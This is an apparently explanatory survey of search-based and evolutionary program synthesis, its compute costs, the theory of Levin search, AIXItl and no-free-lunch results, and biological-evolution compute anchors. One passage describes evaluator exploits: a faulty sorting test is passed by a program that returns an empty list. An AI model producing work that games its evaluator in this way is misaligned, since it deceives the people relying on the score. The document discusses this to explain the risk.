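# Evolutionary and Search-Based Program Synthesis and Its Compute Requirements

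## Program search: basic ideas and how its cost is counted

*Program Synthesis*, by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, defines program synthesis as the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed in some kind of specification. Researchers traditionally treated this as a theorem-proving problem, because a constructive proof that a correct output exists for every input contains a method for computing that output. *Search-based Program Synthesis*, by Alur, Singh and colleagues (2018), notes that provers that do this at scale have been difficult to build, and describes an alternative in which one fixes a set of admissible programs and searches through it.

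Program search here means generating many programs, scoring each one automatically and keeping the best. The user specifies what the program must do, and the search finds a way to do it. To get a sorting program, for instance, a user states that the output must hold exactly the same numbers as the input, and that no number may be larger than the one after it, without giving any method of sorting. Program search is interesting well outside computer science because somebody with enough computing power might use it to build a capable system that nobody knows how to design.

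### The search loop

Program space is the set of all programs in a given language up to a given length. A candidate is one program that the search has generated and can score. The evaluator is the automatic test that runs a candidate and returns a score; researchers in evolutionary methods usually call it the fitness function. The search budget is the total that a search may use, measured in candidates, time, money or some unit of computation.

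The search is a loop in which the system generates a candidate program, runs it, scores it and decides whether to keep it. The loop stops when a candidate reaches a target score or the budget runs out, and the system returns the best candidate so far. Evaluating a candidate means running it, usually on many test inputs, so the approach has preconditions. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives two: people must be able to express solutions as executable programs, and a computer must be able to score those programs safely with a sufficiently reliable measure. Speeding up a sorting routine easily meets both conditions, while choosing a wise foreign policy meets neither.

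### How fast program space grows

A small language with 32 instructions has 32 possible programs of one instruction, 32 × 32 of two instructions, and 32^8 of eight instructions, which is 2^40 or about 1.1 trillion. Including all the shorter programs adds only about 3%. A machine that tests a million programs a second needs about 13 days to test every eight-instruction program and about 36,500 years to test all 2^60 programs of twelve instructions.

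Faster hardware only slightly increases the length of program a search can reach, because each extra instruction multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. A machine a thousand times faster can search programs only two instructions longer in the same time, and most useful software is far longer than twelve instructions.

The raw count somewhat overstates the problem, since many programs in the space do the same thing, such as x + y and y + x. Alur and colleagues describe a search that keeps only one of any two expressions that give the same value on every test input so far, and builds longer expressions only from the ones it kept. This can remove a great many candidates, but it does not, in general, prevent the growth in their number.

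Program space is also hard to search for reasons other than its size. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) lists several ways in which it differs from the spaces that ordinary optimisation methods handle. Programs vary in length and structure, so there is no natural measure of how close one is to another. Scores are also irregular, since changing one character can make a working program crash, so methods that follow a smooth slope uphill have no such slope to use.

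### Where the candidates come from

The simplest way to generate candidates is enumeration, trying programs in a fixed order, typically shortest first. A closely related method draws programs at random. Both are forms of blind search, in which earlier scores don't affect which programs are tried next.

Alur and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. The specification is that the result must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. A plausible run begins with the candidate "x", which fails when x is 0 and y is 1. The next candidate, "y", fails when x is 1 and y is 0. The constant 1 passes both of those tests but fails when both numbers are 0. The sum x + y passes all three but fails when both numbers are 1. The next candidate, "if x ≤ y then y, else x", is correct for every input. Each failure adds a test that every later candidate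 must pass, so the search rejects wrong candidates sooner. It can also discard fewer expressions as duplicates, because two expressions must now agree on one more input. Even with these tests, the search has no measure of which wrong candidates are nearly right and worth improving.

Evolutionary search does have such a notion. It changes or recombines earlier candidates and favours those that scored well. Its best-known form without a language model is genetic programming, which breeds a population of programs over many generations. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, describe the two main operations:

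- Mutation replaces a randomly chosen part of a program with new random material. The program (x + y) + 3 might lose its 3 and become (x + y) + (y × x/2).
- Crossover takes a part from each of two parents. From (x + y) + 3 and (y + 1) × (x/2), it might produce (x/2) + 3.

A common way to choose parents is to draw a few programs at random from the population and let the best of them reproduce. Good programs then have more offspring, but average ones still have some. Poli and colleagues explain that if one unusually good program filled the next generation with its descendants, the population would lose its variety and the run could stall.

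Evolutionary search depends on partial scores indicating how close a program is to the solution. Selection can guide the search by favoring a program that passes six of ten tests over one that passes five, provided the first is closer to the solution. When every program except the correct one scores zero, selection has no more guidance than blind search.

A large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and code, can also write the candidates. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is a prominent example. In the common design that Liang and colleagues describe, the system shows the model one or more earlier programs with good scores, and the model proposes an edit or combines their ideas. The loop is the same as in genetic programming, except that the model's proposals replace random changes.

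*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes a language model as implicitly restricting the search to a learned subset of plausible programs. The main advantage is that this subset is a tiny fraction of the whole program space, but the best program may lie outside it.

A language model can generate candidate programs without an evolutionary loop. In independent sampling, the system draws each candidate from the model without showing it earlier ones, then keeps the best. This is a natural baseline for an evolutionary system because it helps show whether evolution contributed to finding a good program or whether the model would have produced it anyway after enough attempts.

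### Counting the cost

To a first approximation, all of these methods have the same cost formula:

cost of a search = number of candidates × (cost of generating one + cost of scoring one)

Search methods differ in whether their compute use comes mainly from the number of candidate programs or from generating each one. Blind search uses almost no compute to generate a candidate but needs enormous numbers of them. Generating candidates with a language model takes much more compute per candidate, but is intended to require far fewer.

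Poli and colleagues give a more detailed formula for genetic programming. Running time is roughly the product of the number of runs, generations per run, population size, average program length and number of test cases. The first three factors give the number of candidates, and the last two give the steps needed to score one. They advise a population of at least 500 and note that runs typically last between ten and fifty generations. With 500 programs and fifty generations, a single run scores 25,000 candidates. If the average program has 50 elements and is tested on 100 cases, the run takes about 125 million elementary steps, which is very little for a modern computer.

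People report the compute used by a search in several units, which have to be converted before searches can be compared. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines this as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually hold numbers with a fractional part. In practice, it means one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate.

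Language models process text in pieces called tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Models that reason before answering also produce tokens that the user never sees, and these count as output. Producing a short program can therefore take a lot of hidden text and compute.

The number of FLOP per token depends on how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the network has. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives about 2 FLOP per parameter per token for running a model and about 6 for training one. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters receives a prompt of 8,000 tokens and writes 2,000 tokens in reply. Producing that candidate takes 2 × 100 billion × 10,000, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

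A GPU-day is the use of one GPU, the type of chip that runs most neural networks, for one day. The amount of computation in a GPU-day depends on the chip. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has a listed speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, or about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The listed speed is best treated as an upper limit, because real applications do not reach it, according to *How much AI inference can we do*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To produce text, the chip must also move the model's parameters through its memory, and that movement is usually the bottleneck.

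Even at that ceiling, the model in the example produces only about 13,500 candidates per GPU-day. The machine that tests a million short programs a second tests 86 billion in a day, over six million times as many. If a day on either machine costs the same, the language model is more cost-effective only if each of its candidates is more than six million times as likely to succeed. In the 32-instruction language, getting between four and five instructions right without searching for them gives that advantage. A model that is reasonably good at predicting instructions can easily do this for all but very short programs.

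Scoring a candidate can instead take more compute than writing it. If the evaluator has to train a small neural network for an hour on one A100, scoring uses up to about 10^18 FLOP, several hundred times the compute used to write the candidate. The choice of generator then hardly affects the total compute per candidate, and the way to save compute is to score fewer candidates or to filter out bad ones with a test that uses less compute.

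The formula omits some expenses. The largest is usually training the language model. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as generating three billion candidates. Someone had to pay for all of that training, but a user who rents access to an existing model pays only a small share. The formula also omits the hours people spend writing and debugging the evaluator, and earlier failed searches count only if the people reporting the cost choose to add them.

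### What people still have to know

Poli and colleagues describe genetic programming as solving problems without requiring the user to know or specify the form of the solution in advance. This is accurate but easy to over-interpret, because people can know at least three different things about a problem.

They can know how a solution works. This is design knowledge: in the sorting example, knowing a procedure that puts numbers in order.

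To write an evaluator, a person needs to know how to recognise a solution. This is easy for sorting but very hard for a program that gives good advice, and a search cannot start until somebody has produced at least a passable evaluator.

Users can also know which building blocks to search over. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five things that the user must specify before a run: the program's possible inputs and constants, the basic functions it may combine, the fitness measure, the settings of the run and the rule for stopping it. The first two can carry a good deal of knowledge about the problem. For a robot that mops floors, Poli and colleagues suggest functions such as move, turn and swish the mop, and choosing these requires already knowing much of what mopping involves.

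A poor choice of building blocks can also make a solution impossible. With only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, the variable x and the constants 0, 1 and 2, no program computes the exponential function exactly, so a longer search cannot find one. Poli and colleagues add that one can guarantee that a set of building blocks is sufficient only when theory or experience with other methods already shows that a solution can be built from it.

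Searching "without design knowledge" therefore means only that nobody has to know how a solution works. Somebody still has to supply the evaluator and the building blocks. When a language model writes the candidates, some design knowledge may still be present, because the model was trained on text and code explaining how to solve similar problems. For example, a user may not know how to sort a list, but the training data contains many sorting programs.

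A mistake in the evaluator is particularly dangerous because the evaluator is the only link between the search and what its users want. An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well without doing the intended task. Under a faulty test, the easiest way to score well is often a useless program. Suppose a test for sorting checks that no number in the output is larger than the one after it, but doesn't check that the output holds the same numbers as the input. A program that returns an empty list then gets a perfect score. It is also much shorter than any real sorting program, so a search that tries short programs first will find it first.

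Three questions remain. Can program search produce capable systems when nobody knows how to design them? How much computation does it take? Does it increase or reduce the number of people who can build powerful systems?

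## What mathematics proves about blind and evolutionary search

In principle, a blind search can solve any problem with a checkable answer, as long as some program solves it, even if nobody knows how that program works. The computer scientist Leonid Levin described such a search in 1973. It is slower than the best program for the problem by no more than a constant factor, but that factor is usually enormous.

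### Levin's universal search

Levin search is for problems that give a result x and ask for an input y that produces it. In factoring, for example, x is a large number and y is a pair of smaller numbers whose product is x. Finding y is hard, but checking it takes a single multiplication. The search runs every possible program on x and checks each program's output.

A search through all possible programs can't wait for each one to finish before starting the next, because some programs never stop. Levin's solution gives every program p a share 2^-l(p) of the running time, where l(p) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half as much. The shares must not add up to more than 1, which is guaranteed if no program is the beginning of another.

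Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version by Li and Vitányi that works in phases:

1. In phase i, the search runs each program p shorter than i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps.
2. It checks every output and stops if one is correct.
3. Otherwise it begins phase i + 1, in which each program gets twice as many steps.

Suppose that the solution is a 40-bit program that needs 1,000 steps. In phase 50 it gets 2^10 = 1,024 steps, so it finishes. That phase takes at most 2^50 steps in total, and all the earlier phases together take less than that. Up to a small factor, the general rule is

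time of the search ≈ 2^l(p) × t

where t is the time that program p needs, including the time to check its answer.

If t is one millisecond, a 40-bit solution takes about 35 years to find. Forty bits is eight instructions in the 32-instruction language of the previous section. A 100-bit solution, or twenty instructions, takes about 4 × 10^19 years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

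The factor 2^l(p) depends on the solution program and not on x. So if a fast method of factoring exists, the running time of Levin search grows no faster with the size of x than that method's does. Anyone could write the search today without knowing the method, but the factor 2^l(p) gives it almost no practical value for programs of ordinary length.

A program that runs in time t and gets a share q of the search time takes about t/q to find. A better guess about which programs are likely to work shortens the search by giving those programs larger shares. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) considers Levin's guarantee when a language model makes that guess.

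A cleverer schedule is less promising. ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search* lists a 2010 report in which Luca Trevisan studies whether the running time of universal search, which grows exponentially with program length, could instead grow polynomially, as a fixed power of that length. There is reason to doubt it, because this would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. For any puzzle with an easily checked answer, there is a program that merely prints the answer and is barely longer than it. A polynomial-time universal search would find that program quickly, and so would solve every such puzzle quickly.

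### Hutter's algorithm and AIXItl

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer takes as long as producing it. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n^3 steps, and Hutter cites another that takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. Nobody knows whether a method that takes n^2 log n steps exists.

Hutter's algorithm gets around the checking problem by searching for proofs as well as programs. It starts from a specification, such as the standard multiplication method, and divides the machine among three processes:

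- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length and picks out any which establish that some program p always gives the specified output within a time bound t_p.
- Process B gets another 10%. It works out these time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the lowest.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound so far, and it periodically starts again with a doubled time limit and whichever program is then the best.

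For every program p that has such a proof, Hutter shows that the total running time on input x is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

The first term is attractive. If somebody could prove that an n^2 log n method of matrix multiplication works, Hutter's algorithm would match its running time to within a factor of five on large enough matrices, although nobody had found the method or the proof.

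The constants make the algorithm unusable. The first, d_p, is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), or about 5 × 10^31 if the program and its time bound total 100 bits. The second, c_p, is roughly 40 × 2^(L + 1) × L^2 for a proof of L bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as much text as one short sentence, c_p is about 10^309 steps. Hutter describes the bounds on both as "tremendous". He also concedes that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and most of what people want from a capable AI system is poorly specified.

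AIXItl applies a similar idea to agents, meaning programs that repeatedly observe, act and receive a reward. It is a computable version of Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can run. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most time t per action. Before it starts, it searches all proofs up to a chosen length l_P and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their own future reward. At each turn it runs all of these programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate.

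The resulting agent is at least as good, by Hutter's measure of intelligence, as any program within those limits. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives its computation time as on the order of l_P^2 × 2^l_P for setup and 2^l × t for each action. With programs of 100 bits and a millisecond each, each action would take up to 4 × 10^19 years. With programs of one kilobyte, the factor 2^l is about 10^2,408. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concludes that a more desirable agent, one that matches every program with time limit t while using only time t itself, may not exist.

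AIXItl is probably the closest thing to a proof that search can replace design knowledge. But somebody must still supply the reward, and searching without knowing the design takes compute that grows exponentially with the length of the program.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

All of these methods are close to blind search. Evolutionary search learns from earlier scores, but *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that this doesn't make a search much more efficient unless one assumes something about the problem.

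Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that assigns a score to every candidate, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. An algorithm looks at the candidates it has tried and their scores, then picks one that it hasn't tried. After m candidates it has an ordered list of m scores, called d here. The theorem is that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any list d,

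Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over all possible problems. If every problem is equally likely, then, all algorithms have the same chance of producing any given list of scores. They also have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the list. An algorithm that climbs towards better scores does no better on average than one that heads for worse scores, or than random search.

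A small example shows why. If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. When the first candidate scores 1, four of them remain. Each of the other two candidates scores 1 in two of those four problems and 0 in the other two, so the first score gives the algorithm no information about the remaining scores.

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real problems don't come from a uniform distribution. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, state that all algorithms perform equally well on every measure if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives an equally likely problem. For a class of problems, the corresponding condition is that every shuffled version of a problem in the class is also in the class. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which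 No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove that only a negligible fraction of possible classes meet this condition, and argue that classes of practical interest are unlikely to be among them.

Program search certainly violates this condition. Any evaluator that scores programs by their output must give x + y and y + x the same score, but most ways of shuffling the scores among programs would give them different ones.

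This reply is correct, but it shows less than people sometimes assume. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that breaking the condition guarantees only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". Wolpert and Macready had already made the more important point that structure in a problem is not by itself a reason to prefer one algorithm. People have to know the structure and choose an algorithm that fits it.

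Simplicity may be a general enough structure to rely on. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems mostly produce data with short descriptions, and finds that even randomly initialised language models favour such sequences. Its argument is about learning from data. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) likewise finds that a preference for simplicity gives some learning algorithms an advantage.

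Simplicity is much less helpful for search, which needs something more specific. Everitt and colleagues assume that a problem becomes about half as likely with every extra bit in its shortest description. Some algorithms then do better than others, but the average number of candidates that any algorithm must try still grows in proportion to the size of the search space, |X|. The cause is a family of needle-in-a-haystack problems, in which one candidate scores 1 and all the others score 0. These problems are simple to describe, since one need only give the needle's position, but if every position is equally likely, every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/2 tries on average. Everitt and colleagues caution against too much pessimism, because the constant of proportionality could be as small as 2^-100.

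### When selection helps

Local search, which makes small changes to candidates, needs the scores of similar candidates to be related if it is to beat blind search. Researchers call the arrangement of scores over the search space the fitness landscape, and they call candidates one small change apart neighbours. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) identifies a property of landscapes, roughly that neighbours tend to have similar scores, under which local search can provably beat blind search.

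Mathematicians have worked out how much this is worth for very simple evolutionary searches. The simplest, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, has one parent and one offspring at a time, and its candidates are strings of n bits:

1. Start with a random string.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, which means one flip per copy on average.
3. Keep the copy if it scores at least as well as the original, and otherwise keep the original. Return to step 2.

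The standard easy problem for this algorithm is OneMax, where the score is the number of 1s in the string. Suppose s bits are still wrong. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) bounds the speed of progress by considering copies in which one wrong bit flips and nothing else changes. The chance of such a copy is at least s/(e × n), where e is about 2.718, so the average wait for an improvement is at most e × n/s steps. Adding up the waits for s from n down to 1 gives about e × n × ln n steps, or 1,250 for n = 100.

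The algorithm does slightly better because it starts with about half the bits right and sometimes corrects two at once. The more precise formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070 steps. The last bit takes a quarter of those steps, because by then most mutations do nothing useful.

At the other extreme is the needle problem, in which only the string of all 1s scores. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) derives the exact expected time, which is about 1.58 × 2^n steps, or 2 × 10^30 for n = 100. Trying the strings in random order without repeats takes about a third as long, because the evolutionary algorithm does not record which strings it has tried and often repeats them.

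Several problems lie in between. In LeadingOnes, the score is the number of 1s before the first 0, so only one particular bit can raise it at any time. A variant that Doerr and Kelley analyse adds a point only when a whole block of bits is right, with the blocks in order from the left. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) covers a landscape like OneMax except that all strings within k bits of the target have the same score, apart from the target itself. The time is then on the order of n^k/k!. Applied to strings of 100 bits, the formulas give approximately these figures:

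| What raises the score | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| Every correct bit (OneMax) | 1,070 |
| Every correct bit, in order from the left (LeadingOnes) | 8,600 |
| Every correct block of ten bits, in order from the left | 200,000 |
| Every correct bit, until only five are wrong | 130 million |
| Only the complete solution (the needle) | 2 × 10^30 |

Blind search without repeats needs about 6 × 10^29 steps in every row.

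The third row is perhaps the most relevant to program search. Within a block the algorithm has no guidance and moves at random, yet dividing one needle of 100 bits into ten needles of ten bits reduces the search time by a factor of about 10^25. An evaluator that scores a program on ten tests of increasing difficulty could have a similar effect if a small change to a program that passed the earlier tests were enough to pass the next one. But people have to find such tests, which requires knowing what the intermediate stages of a solution can do. That takes less knowledge than understanding how the solution works, but considerably more than recognising a solution.

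Selection can also slow the search. Suppose the score of an n-bit string is its number of 0s, except that the string of all 1s gets the highest score of all. The algorithm quickly reaches the string of all 0s and then must flip every bit at once, which has a probability of 1 in n^n in any one step. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) cites functions with expected times of this order. For n = 100, this means about 10^200 steps, compared with about 10^30 for trying every string.

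Search can be slow even on a landscape with no traps. Hwang and colleagues also cite "long path" problems, in which a route of steadily rising scores leads to the solution but winds through so much of the space that following it takes exponential time. Running time also depends on the choice of operators. An algorithm with both mutation and crossover solves one problem they cite in polynomial time, while the (1+1) algorithm needs exponential time.

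The good results are poor estimates for software because each bit in OneMax contributes to the score independently, whereas an instruction in a program may be useful only if several others are already in place. Real program landscapes probably contain some regions like OneMax and some like the needle, and the flat regions could easily account for nearly all of the compute.

### What it costs to do without gradients

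People rarely use evolutionary search when candidates differ only in a set of numbers, such as the parameters of a neural network, and the score changes smoothly with those numbers. Gradient descent takes much less computation in these cases. It uses the derivative for each parameter, which is how fast the score changes when that parameter changes slightly, to move every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score.

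The advantage comes from how much information each run provides. Running a network and scoring it once yields one number. One could estimate all the derivatives from scores alone by changing each parameter in turn and running the network again, but for 100 billion parameters that means 100 billion extra runs. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing derivatives in neural networks, computes them all by working backwards through the steps of a single run. By the counts in the previous section, a run with all its derivatives takes about three times as many FLOPs as a run without them.

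Methods that use only scores commonly change all the parameters at once in a random direction, rather than one at a time, and compare the scores at two points. This measures the slope in that direction, and the average of many such measurements is close to the full gradient. However, the estimates are very noisy. *DPZero* (2023) explains that with d parameters, each step has to be d times smaller than with true gradients, so the process takes d times as long.

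*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) finds that reaching error ε takes about 1/ε^2 steps with gradients and d/ε^2 with pairs of function values, where d is the number of parameters. It also proves that no method can do substantially better. The lower bounds from that line of work apply to scores with random noise. They left open whether exact scores might allow a shortcut, since a single exact score can depend on every parameter at once.

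Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, show that there is essentially no shortcut. They consider functions that are convex, or bowl-shaped, with a limit on how steep they can be. Any method that sees only exact values, however it chooses its next point, needs at least

c × d × min(d, 1/ε^2) / log(min(d, 1/ε^2))

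evaluations in the worst case, where c is a constant. Known methods come within logarithmic factors of this. With a million parameters and an acceptable error of 0.01, gradient descent takes on the order of 10^4 steps, while a method without gradients takes on the order of 10^10 evaluations, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even if each gradient costs as much as three evaluations, the difference is a factor of several hundred thousand.

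This is a worst case, and some problems are much easier. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) shows that the penalty can shrink greatly when the score is sensitive to only a few directions of change, and that it can disappear for linear regression. This may help explain why evolution strategies, which don't use gradients, work at all on neural networks with very many parameters.

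The comparison is also irrelevant to much of program search, where there is no gradient to follow. Gradient descent can only adjust the numbers inside a design that a person or a search method has already chosen.

### What the proofs leave open

Levin's formula requires the length of a solution and its running time, and nobody knows either for the shortest program that would count as a highly capable AI system. An error of 100 bits in the length, or about a dozen characters of text, changes the estimated compute by a factor of about 10^30. An existing capable program puts an upper limit on the shortest length, but no general procedure can compute it exactly.

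A short program might also be slow. For instance, it could contain little more than a learning rule and acquire everything else from experience. In Levin's formula, doubling a program's running time increases the search time as much as adding one bit to its length, so a program that needed 10^24 FLOP of training would be about as hard to find as an instantaneous one that was 80 bits longer.

The landscape is equally uncertain. Every theorem about evolutionary algorithms in this section assumes a fully specified scoring rule, which makes it possible to calculate how often a mutation helps. Nobody can do this for a program that carries out scientific research, because nobody knows which partial or defective versions of it would score better than others. The expected search times for OneMax and the needle already differ by 27 orders of magnitude at 100 bits, so a theoretical estimate for such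 a program could be wrong by more than that. Better estimates have to come from searches that have succeeded, and by far the largest of these is biological evolution.

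## What biological evolution suggests about the compute needed for intelligence

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any knowledge of how brains work. This is the best available evidence that a search can succeed without design knowledge, and researchers have used evolution to estimate how much computation such a search needs.

Evolution was not blind search. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Each letter of DNA has four possible values, so even 10^40 creatures could try every possible genome only up to a length of 66 letters. The human genome has about three billion letters, so either the fitness landscape guided selection a great deal, or intelligence arose on Earth through extraordinary luck.

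### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

Philosophers and technologists, including David Chalmers and Hans Moravec, had argued that engineers can probably produce intelligence because evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this. In one, engineers may use any method, so the argument needs some independent reason to be optimistic about engineers. The other version is about program search, and it runs as follows:

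1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as took place in our evolutionary past.
4. Before long, then, people will be able to produce human-level intelligence by running genetic algorithms.

Nobody in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence. It is much harder to establish that it did so without extreme luck, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. The premise about computers can be checked, at least roughly, with arithmetic.

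### Counting neurons

Most of what evolution did is irrelevant to someone who wants only intelligence. Cells, for example, had to evolve a way to store energy, while a computer runs on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider only animals with nervous systems, which have existed for less than a billion years. This excludes the 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar organisms alive today, leaving about 10^19 insects and far fewer larger animals.

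This estimate is based on the number of neurons rather than animals because the evaluator usually takes most of the compute in an evolutionary search, and an evaluator for intelligence would probably have to let each simulated brain develop, learn and think. If every insect had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, the world would contain 10^24 insect neurons. This figure is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives a total of 10^25.

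To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

and the last factor depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Multiplying the speed by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total:

| Type of simulation | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
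| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons made up of many separate compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end appears to be a mistake for 10^34, since 10^31 would mean a thousandth of a FLOP/s per neuron. They also conclude that another century of progress in computing would not be enough, which fits 10^34 better. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16 FLOP/s, and computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would bring the speed to about 10^31.

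Total compute is a more useful measure than compute per second, because ordinary chips probably can't simulate a billion years of neural activity in one year, no matter how many are used. They would have to simulate each millisecond of a neuron's activity in a trillionth of a second, and a single clock cycle of a typical processor takes about 300 times as long. A literal rerun of evolution would have to continue for centuries or simulate much less than a billion years.

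### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate of this kind is by Ajeya Cotra. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, recounts that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her report uses six comparisons with biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Of the six, the evolution anchor requires the most compute.

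Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes the calculation in full. It starts with nematodes, a group of tiny worms. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and Cotra assumes that each one's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Today's seven billion humans come close to this, at 7 × 10^24, if a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, but for most of evolutionary history there were few humans or none. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode. The first neurons appeared roughly 10^16 seconds ago, so

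10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

This is close to the lowest total in the table above because, at 1 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons also perform 10^25 FLOP/s. The agreement offers little reassurance, since a different neuron model raises their estimate by up to ten orders of magnitude. The figure for the human brain is about as uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a range of 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for it.

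Cotra's hypothesis is that human-designed architectures and training methods will be about as efficient as natural selection. Many readers have instead used the anchor as an upper bound, reasoning that people should be able to do at least as well as a process with no foresight. Cotra gave the anchor only 10% weight in her overall forecast. She also wrote that it should leave substantial room for the possibility that more than 10^41 FLOP is necessary, although she disagreed with that view herself. She expected better algorithms to lower the requirement to about 10^36 FLOP by 2100.

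### The environment

Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a simulation of evolution must include animals' surroundings as well as their neurons. Sempere objects that Cotra's formula leaves out the surroundings. He compares this to training the Go program AlphaGo, which requires simulating the board as well as the network.

He doesn't know how detailed the world has to be, and suggests a range from the computer game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to the whole Earth at the precision of today's atmospheric simulations. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running Minecraft hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the hardware of one atmospheric simulation for that long would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41. But these totals are of little help, because one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms, and an atmospheric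 simulation does not include the food they would need.

A more useful calculation appears in the comments on Sempere's post. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, then another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment hardly changes the total. This would provide about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly one powerful graphics card, for each 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface. That may well be enough for a decent simulation of the terrain, but it is only a few thousand FLOP/s for each of 10^21 worms. Giving every worm a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the estimate of total compute by about seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP. Sempere adds that the squares can't run independently because objects move between them, and that keeping the whole world consistent would take more computation and memory.

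At the far extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose argues that a true upper bound requires simulating molecules, because evolution changes DNA. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the estimate by multiplying 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, by a million to cover all other life and its surroundings, and by 10^16 seconds. Assuming one FLOP per atom per second, which they consider much too low, the total is 10^60 FLOP.

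Cotra's report concludes that the environment probably won't account for most of the compute. Text, images and video take almost no compute to present to a model. Game engines take about as much as the models that currently play the games, and a larger model could still learn more from the same games. Some abstract mathematical environments may also take very little compute to run, yet be rich enough to produce great intelligence. These points are reasonable for training AI in general, but they are less convincing as a defence of an upper bound. The evolution anchor is attractive because evolution is known to have worked, and nobody knows whether a search that used mathematical puzzles as its environment would work too.

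### The space of designs

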